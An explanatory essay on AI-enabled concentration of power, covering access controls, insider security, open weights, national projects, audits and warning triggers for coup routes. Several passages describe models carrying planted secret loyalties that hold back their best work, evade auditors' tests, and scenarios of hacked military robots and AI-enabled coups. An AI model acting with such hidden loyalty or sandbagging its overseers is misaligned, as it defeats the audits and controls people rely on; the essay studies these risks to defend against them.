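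Giving no one access is hard. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for weapons designs from everyone, including its own staff, but employees often use versions without guardrails for research and testing. Forethought suggests that developers could stop routinely making such versions and instead remove the guardrails for one approved test at a time, perhaps deleting the altered model afterwards.

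If several trusted actors are to have access, who they are matters as well as how many there are. Forethought would give AI research capabilities to employees from several teams and to auditors, because otherwise one group could create secret loyalties too sophisticated for anyone else to detect. When a company uses a powerful hacking model to find flaws in its own systems, Forethought would exclude executives and the staff who do the final stages of training from the work, since they are best placed to plant a secret loyalty. It also suggests having several people oversee the work, so that no one person is alone in knowing about an important flaw.

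It also matters who chooses the trusted actors. *The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Project Glasswing did not remove the risk of power concentration, because a small coalition still controlled access to the model.

### Security against outsiders and insiders

RAND's security levels are designed to prevent theft of model weights. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and although SL3 does, RAND is mainly concerned with those who might take the weights, such as a disgruntled employee. A chief executive can misuse a model without copying it. Some of RAND's measures would still help. Under SL3, for example, developers should avoid uses of the model that bypass monitoring. But a company could meet that standard with monitors who look only for theft and report to the chief executive.

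Anthropic's policy has dealt with insiders in two very different ways. The 2025 version required models that crossed the lower weapons threshold to meet a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), and GovAI explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard. It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new wording excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders who weren't working for any state.

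The current version, 3.4, contains a much more ambitious recommendation. Anthropic thinks the developer of a model past the automated-research threshold should make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use it to do catastrophic harm. The developer would probably need an internal usage policy, with controls to stop staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. Anthropic used the same words in April, but they appear only among its recommendations for the whole industry.

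Anthropic's 2026 wording about chief executives is only a recommendation, and its plan for itself at that threshold is weaker. The planned logs of AI development could reveal misuse by insiders, but Anthropic doesn't promise controls that the chief executive can't override. It does promise to keep protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, but its 2025 commitment to that standard excluded threats from sophisticated insiders.

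In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the recommendation, which improves on leaving executives out. Its effect would depend on what the internal usage policy prohibited. If the policy banned work on pathogens but not the drafting of emergency decrees, a chief executive could still use the model to help a president take power. Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk are threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". These would probably cover a sudden coup in a major country but might not cover the slow capture of its courts.

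### The case for and against open weights

Publishing a model's weights ends exclusive access to that model, because anyone with enough computing power can run it. Neither the developer nor a government can later cut off users the way Anthropic's customers were cut off in June 2026. Outsiders can also examine the model for hidden loyalties without asking permission, though they may still lack the training data.

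The main argument against open weights is that a developer can't withdraw a published model if it turns out to be dangerous. Users can train away the model's refusals, and nobody logs what they do with it. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once everyone can download it.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) predicts a longer-term shift towards smaller, decentralised, open models that are easier to improve and to train without anyone noticing. Existing rules are based on the assumption that capable AI needs enormous computing facilities. If the prediction is right, regulators will find it harder to control dangerous uses by monitoring large data centres. A would-be autocrat might then face many more opponents with useful AI, but everyone else might also face more opponents who could build weapons.

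Open weights also make it impossible to follow Forethought's recommendation to share strategic advice while restricting weapons research. A company that hosts a model can try to do this by filtering requests, but anyone who downloads the weights gets every capability the model has.

In late 2026 the best open models are mostly Chinese, and the Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. At the recent pace of progress, that gap is about 7 to 10 points on Epoch's index. If the best public model scores 166, the best open model should score between 156 and 159.

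Courts and newspapers that lost access to closed models could still run fairly good open-weight ones. This protection would weaken if open developers stopped publishing new models, because the old ones would fall behind those of a closed developer whose research is speeding up.

One compromise is to publish weights after a delay, perhaps a year after staff first use the model, so that defenders could repair software in the meantime. This would work less well for biological weapons, because no equivalent of a software patch can quickly protect a whole population from a new pathogen. Open weights therefore seem a good safeguard against concentrated power when a model adds little to the danger from biological weapons, but a very risky one when it adds a lot.

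### One national project or several

A single national project would be easier to guard than several companies. If four developers each have a 5% chance of losing their weights to a foreign state in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 19%, and the state may need only one model. A merged project with all four security budgets might reduce the risk of theft to 2%.

Forethought accepts that centralisation could improve security, and says it could also reduce racing between developers and allow more investment in safety. Centralisation has official support in the United States, where a congressional commission has called for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

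Forethought's main objection to a single project is that nobody outside it could check its models. The project would know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect secret loyalties. If it audited itself, the AI systems doing the audit might be secretly loyal too. If several projects had similar capabilities, a ministry or army could have one developer's AI monitor another's. Without competitors, a single project would also have less commercial reason to release its best models, and the government and army would depend on it for all their AI.

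In one of Forethought's scenarios, the director of a government project in 2030 has a secret loyalty planted in every new system. Outsiders test the systems rigorously but don't detect the loyalty, because the project's abilities are so far ahead of theirs. The director later uses combat robots to surround the White House.

If governments centralise development, Forethought would rather they partner with private companies than nationalise it outright. Several companies could be licensed to adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and the legislature could be required to approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders. Allied countries could share control, as the United States, Britain and Canada did through the joint committee that managed their nuclear weapons work under the Quebec Agreement. These arrangements would help, but a determined government might cancel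 the licences or ignore its allies.

Much of the gain in security may be possible without a merger. Suppose government help reduced each of the four developers' yearly risk of theft from 5% to 1%. The chance of at least one theft in a given year would be about 4%, compared with 2% for the merged project. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a merger should be compared with four well-guarded companies rather than with the companies as they are now. Accepting an extra two percentage points of theft risk seems reasonable if it keeps three other developers that can check the leader. The help would need conditions, though, since it could bring the same security agencies into all four companies. Those agencies should not get unlogged use of the models in return.

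### Designs meant to ease the conflict

The simplest way to combine security with wide access is to let outside bodies use a model through a hosted service while its weights stay in one secure place. But the host can end their access, slow it down or give them a weaker version without telling them. A second copy in a data centre run by an independent body would solve this problem, but it would give thieves a second target.

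Anthropic suggests that this drawback would be smaller if a credible industry-wide safety regime bound developers. They would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights, so they could allow each other to inspect more closely and perhaps even hold backup copies of each other's weights. But they would first have to trust the regime, and it would do nothing to stop a thief from outside it.

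Requiring several people to approve risky actions protects against both theft and misuse. Forethought would apply this to the use of models without guardrails and to research that could help someone plant a secret loyalty. Projects that use a lot of computing power would need more approvals. Forethought also recommends dividing training among several teams, which would make it much harder for someone on only one team to plant a loyalty. One team could write the rules a model should follow, another could write the code that turns rules into training data, a third could produce the data for a particular model, and a fourth could train it.

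An approval requirement works only if the approvers can safely refuse. If three approvers each have an independent 10% chance of accepting an improper request, all three will accept it 0.1% of the time. But if the chief executive can replace anyone who refuses, the request will eventually be approved. At least one approver should therefore be someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, is another weak point because it can remove a model's guardrails. Technical staff routinely do it for legitimate research, so requiring several signatures for every run would slow their work, while exempting small runs would leave an easy way around the rule. Forethought suggests logging every run or automatically testing each model afterwards, but accepts that someone might design the fine-tuning to pass the test. Companies may also resist keeping detailed logs,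 because a court could demand them as evidence.

Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties, but they need to see much more than ordinary users do. Forethought cites an experiment in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. A team that could only question the model failed to find it, while teams with access to the training data succeeded. Forethought would ideally also give auditors the training code and its full change history, but that would make them an attractive target for spies. Auditors could instead question an AI system that reads the secret material and answers without revealing it, but they would have to trust that system. If the auditors' own AI was too weak to find a loyalty, giving them the developer's best research model would help, though that model could itself be secretly loyal.

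A hash can show whether anyone has changed a model, without revealing anything useful to a thief. It is a short string of characters that the developer computes from the weights after training. If even one weight changes, a new hash will almost certainly be different. The developer could give the original hash to a court, a legislative committee and an auditor, and any of them could later ask for a new one and compare the two.

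The comparison is useful only if an independent person can confirm that the calculation used the model in service, not a clean copy kept for inspections. Developers also update their models often, and each update needs a new fingerprint and a new audit. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that somebody planted before the first fingerprint was calculated. It also contains no information about who is using the model, so an unaltered model would pass every check even if the chief executive had sole use of it.

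## Which triggers would fire on each route to a seizure of power

Forethought's 2025 paper describes five main routes to a coup. Four use military AI: robots that answer to one person, robots with a secret loyalty, hacked robots, and a private force built quickly in secret. In the fifth, an elected leader removes the checks on their own power. Later work adds two more routes. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an article from Forethought's newsletter, includes an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, also worries that power could concentrate gradually without a coup.

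A useful trigger has to fire while courts, soldiers, voters or rival companies can still stop the group from seizing power. Somebody also has to be able to act on it.

The control-based column below uses the broader version of the worked trigger. It fires when a holder's best system is more than six months ahead of anything available to people the holder doesn't control, and fewer than five independent bodies can use that system at full strength. The column also covers triggers based on contracts and mergers. The entries are judgements, because nobody has yet taken power by any of these routes with advanced AI.

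| Route | Threshold for one skill | Composite threshold | Control-based trigger | In time? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI answers to one person | No | No | Only if it counts commanders as well as suppliers | Yes, if it applies before delivery | Legislature, developers |
| Secret loyalties | Yes, for automated research | Adds little | Often not | The research threshold, probably; checks at military purchase, no | Company security staff, outside auditors |
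| Hacking of military systems | Yes, and it already has | Adds little | Yes | The threshold, perhaps years early; the control-based trigger, probably | Armed forces, legislature |
| Fast, secret build-up of force | Yes, for automated research | Probably | Yes for a company, perhaps not for a president | Early steps yes, later ones perhaps not | Government, or the legislature if the president is responsible |
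| Elected leader removes checks | No | No | Only if the leader gets exclusive access or merges the developers | Sometimes very early | Legislature, courts, voters |
| Autocracy overtakes democracies | Yes, but it may slow the wrong side | Same problem | Yes, but nobody can enforce it | Possibly | Other governments |
| Gradual concentration, no coup | No | Only as a call to prepare | No | No clear point of no return | Legislature, voters |

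### Military AI that answers to one person

*Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the rarity of coups in democracies to legitimacy, professional norms, and the many officials who can each block a decision. All three protections work only if a plotter needs many people to cooperate. An army of robots that obeys one person removes that need, and a test of the robots' abilities won't reveal whom they obey.

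The contract trigger can miss this route too. Suppose an army buys 20,000 robots, a quarter from each of four developers, and so stays within the limit on single suppliers. If all the robots put the president's orders first, one person still commands the whole force. Buying from several developers protects against a loyalty that one developer planted, but not against one that the customer ordered. The rule therefore also needs a limit on how much of the force any one person can command, as Forethought recommends.

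According to Forethought, today's military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. A safe autonomous robot would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a commander insisted it was legal, and armies may not want to buy one. A leader could also use AI to write legal justifications that get the robots to take part in a coup. A legislative committee reviewing a contract for such robots would therefore need to test them with clever arguments as well as flagrantly illegal orders. Developers could help by refusing to train robots to put one person above the law.

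### Secret loyalties

A capability threshold probably works best on the secret-loyalty route. A secret loyalty becomes much easier to plant unnoticed once AI does the research, and a threshold for automated research should fire at roughly that point. Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for automated research, so this trigger has arguably fired already.

The control-based trigger might not fire if the model is secretly loyal, because such a model can hold back its best work from everyone except the person it serves. Five independent bodies might formally have access to the same full-strength model as the chief executive, which would keep the trigger from firing even if only the chief executive got the model's best work. The bodies could compare the model with a rival's, but if the company were far enough ahead, its model could hold back a great deal and still look like the best one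 available.

Forethought warns that the crucial time to prevent secret loyalties may come long before an army buys anything. If a company trains a new generation of models every four months and the army takes two years to buy its robots, six generations could inherit the loyalty, and each could work hard to pass the army's tests. Preventing secret loyalties therefore falls mainly to the company's own security staff and outside auditors.

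American policy gives outsiders little power to do this. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on internal controls. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

### Hacking of military systems

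The hacking threshold fired in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. In 2025, Forethought judged that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking them to enable a coup. If armies take another ten years to automate, the warning will have come ten years early. That would help if armies used the time to secure their systems, but OpenAI's framework doesn't require them to.

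In Forethought's scenario, a government centralises AI development and restricts the most dangerous capabilities, while the president and a few officials keep the best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes the president, the president hacks the army's robots, disables some, and uses the rest to impose martial law. Restricting access is a normal response to a capability threshold, but here it leaves the president with tools that nobody else can match. The control-based trigger could fire as soon as the restriction took effect, perhaps before the army had received the robots. It would have to measure the president's lead in hacking separately, because their overall lead might be small.

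A commander-in-chief would need to hack the army's own robots only if they refused illegal orders. Blocking the first route by making robots refuse such orders could therefore push a determined president towards hacking them, so a legislature that reviews command structures also has to ask who has the best hacking tools.

### A fast, secret build-up of force

Building a private army today takes many people and a lot of time, so others notice. Forethought expects this to change once AI can do both the research and the manufacturing. One project's AI could then do more thinking about weapons in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

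In its scenario, a company replaces all its employees with AI and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, uses them against key officials, and takes over as head of state.

A company with no human staff would set off several triggers on its way to seizing power. The threshold for automated research would probably fire first. A composite threshold is more useful here than on the other routes, because the company would need AI that is good at research, engineering and logistics together. The control-based trigger would fire when the company's lead passed six months, provided it kept its best model to itself.

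The main difficulty is speed. If the company's research ran at 12 times the old pace, it would make about two years of ordinary progress in the 60 days that the example trigger allows for sharing the model. Officials would probably get the two-day notice in time, and monitors might start reading the logs in time, but the company could share the model too late. The government would have to use the early notice to inspect the factories, since robots that make household goods one month could make drones the next.

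A president could instead abuse military purchasing to build a personal guard. If the guard used the same AI as the rest of the army, the control-based trigger wouldn't fire. Auditors who check the defence budget for the legislature would be more likely to notice the abuse.

### An elected leader who removes checks

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI eliminates those constraints. This route is slow, but it can produce one of the earliest warnings. In Forethought's scenario, the leader begins by putting all frontier AI development under a new government agency and taking sole access to its best systems. The leader later wins elections by landslides, puts the public under surveillance, and eventually dissolves the legislature. The first step is hard to hide, so a trigger based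 on mergers could fire years before the legislature is dissolved.

But a leader can skip that step. Selective enforcement of the law needs only cheap AI that anyone can buy, so no trigger in the table would fire. Forethought is especially concerned about leaders who replace the staff of bodies that exist to check them, such as electoral commissions. A law could require the legislature's consent before anyone automated such a body, which would give warning while the body still had staff who could object. The law would do little good if the leader's party controlled the legislature and gave its consent.

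### An autocracy that overtakes the democracies

An autocrat who already rules without checks doesn't need a coup at home, so the danger is that their country gets so far ahead in AI that they can dictate to the rest of the world.

Capability thresholds could make this route more likely. Suppose a democracy's best developer is three months ahead of an autocracy's. It crosses a threshold and pauses for six months, as it promised, while the autocracy's developer continues at the old pace. By the end of the pause, the autocracy's developer is three months ahead. Protecting model weights would still help to prevent this, because stealing them may be the quickest way for an autocracy to catch up, though the same protection can concentrate power within a country.

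The control-based trigger's conditions might be met inside the autocracy, but there would be no independent judge or legislature to notify. Other governments would have to watch for the lead themselves and respond with export controls, joint research or negotiations. Chips and data centres would give them some evidence, but they couldn't test the autocracy's secret models.

A democracy could also become a threat to other countries if a coup succeeded there. Forethought points out that very rapid AI progress might give one country extreme dominance over all others. Whoever seized power in that country could then effectively control the rest of the world.

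### Gradual concentration with no coup

Hadshar described this route in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. In her example, the United States still holds elections, but small groups inside the parties use AI systems to choose the candidates, and those systems favour the technology companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

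*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence even if nobody tried to take it. States and companies serve human interests partly because they need people's work, and that reason disappears once machines do the work better. This danger is broader than power concentration because it need not leave a small group in charge, but the early stages could look much the same.

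None of the triggers is designed for a shift in power caused by automation, which could happen even if every model were on sale to the public and five developers were equally advanced. *Extreme power concentration* explains that automation shifts power even when nobody has a decisive lead, because income moves from workers to the owners of capital, who are far fewer.

An economic measure might give a better warning. Hadshar compares AI with oil, which tends to make governments less accountable when it pays for most of what they do. She estimates that oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If taxes on AI companies supplied 10% of a country's revenue and that share rose by five percentage points a year, it would reach Norway's level after four years and the Gulf states' level after twelve. The legislature would have the eight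 years between those points to act.

These percentages are a rough guide at best. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when the oil money arrived, which may matter more than its lower share. Hadshar also sees some hope in the order of events, because manual work may become more valuable before robots replace it. Workers could then gain bargaining power for a time and use it to strengthen institutions.

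### How likely the routes are

nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that the future will end up in the hands of fewer than 25 people. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers want. Someone who gave the first assumption an 80% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first came true, would get a contribution of about 9% to the overall risk (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23). They would then have to add any risk from futures where the assumptions fail.

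More than half of the 23% comes from routes that include a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies and a partnership between a democratic country's leader and a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. nonplus thinks these are less likely mainly because a government can notice and intervene when a company in its own country is growing too powerful.

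These figures, published on 26 November 2026, are the judgements of one author, nonplus, who says the ranges are wide. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model may make the judgements more consistent, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, another LessWrong post, gives a very different number, a chance of more than 50% that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. The estimate is for a different outcome, since an autocracy could have more than 25 people in charge. The limit of 25 also excludes milder versions of Hadshar's future, in which a fairly broad set of organisations holds power and elections no longer matter much.

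### What this implies for rules that bind only developers

The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total. If rules for developers blocked every route that involves only a company leader, and nothing else changed, nonplus's total would fall from 23% to about 15%. The actual drop might be smaller, because an executive who couldn't take power alone might look for a partner in government.

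However, rules for developers can also affect the partnership route, since the head of government needs a company to supply the AI. If a company must log all use of its best model and let outsiders read the logs, its chief executive can't lawfully give a president secret use of it. Stead and Hobbs call Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War a "warning shot" for how risks of power concentration will arise. In that dispute, a developer resisted a government, though a president can turn to a more willing supplier. On the route through a foreign autocracy, domestic rules can do little beyond protecting the weights.

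The 8% estimate also depends on a government that can see what companies are doing and still has the power to stop them. Cotra (2026, *Could a company overpower nations?*) doubts that this will last if AI rapidly speeds up AI research. A company a few months ahead could then develop AI vastly more powerful than its rivals' systems, and the police and armed forces might depend on it completely. Requiring companies to disclose their internal models might help keep the estimate as low as 8%, but the requirement would have to start before the government became dependent.

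Cotra also suggests requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Companies would need controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training, and a third party would check that they complied.

The sales rule has the advantage that nobody would need to measure a lead. But it could force a company either to release a model that its staff consider unsafe or to give up using it internally. The rule about obeying the law would help most with the first two routes, provided it also covered models built for the government.

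Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues, with low confidence, that it would be better for a government to lead the first project to reach human-level general AI, because corporate governance isn't designed to control political power. A chief executive might outwit the company's board or collude with it. But if nonplus is right about where most of the risk lies, a government-led project could make a corporate seizure of power less likely while increasing the larger risk of one from within government.

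### Objections to the scenarios

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, argued that armies adopt technology very slowly, because existing suppliers resist competition and officers distrust systems they don't understand. Hadshar replied that this worries her more, because an army with little practice at vetting AI might move slowly for years and then rush when a rival pulled ahead. The Manhattan Project took only four or five years under wartime pressure.

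Qureshi's objection is a good reason to expect the first three routes to take longer, since they require an army that already uses autonomous systems. It applies much less to the other four, which don't require one.

Qureshi also asked why almost everyone would fail to stop an outcome that almost nobody wants. Today's rich and powerful would lose influence too, and voters already distrust AI companies. Hadshar thinks people might fail because events move too fast or because they can't tell what is happening. Voters who have lost their jobs might also care more about handouts than about checks on power. These explanations are plausible for gradual concentration, where no single event would alarm people. They're less convincing for an open attempt by a company leader to seize power, which would give the government, rival companies and most of the public a common enemy.

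Hadshar concedes that if AI stopped improving, she would expect power to become only moderately concentrated, as it has before. She and her colleague Tom Davidson, who led the 2025 paper, both take coups and economic change seriously, but she gives more weight than he does to wealth and to people's ability to understand events.

A reader who commented on Cotra's article thought a government was much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, than to let one overpower it. The executive branch might then decide which models to release and what values to train into them, leaving company leaders with much less power and the president with much more.
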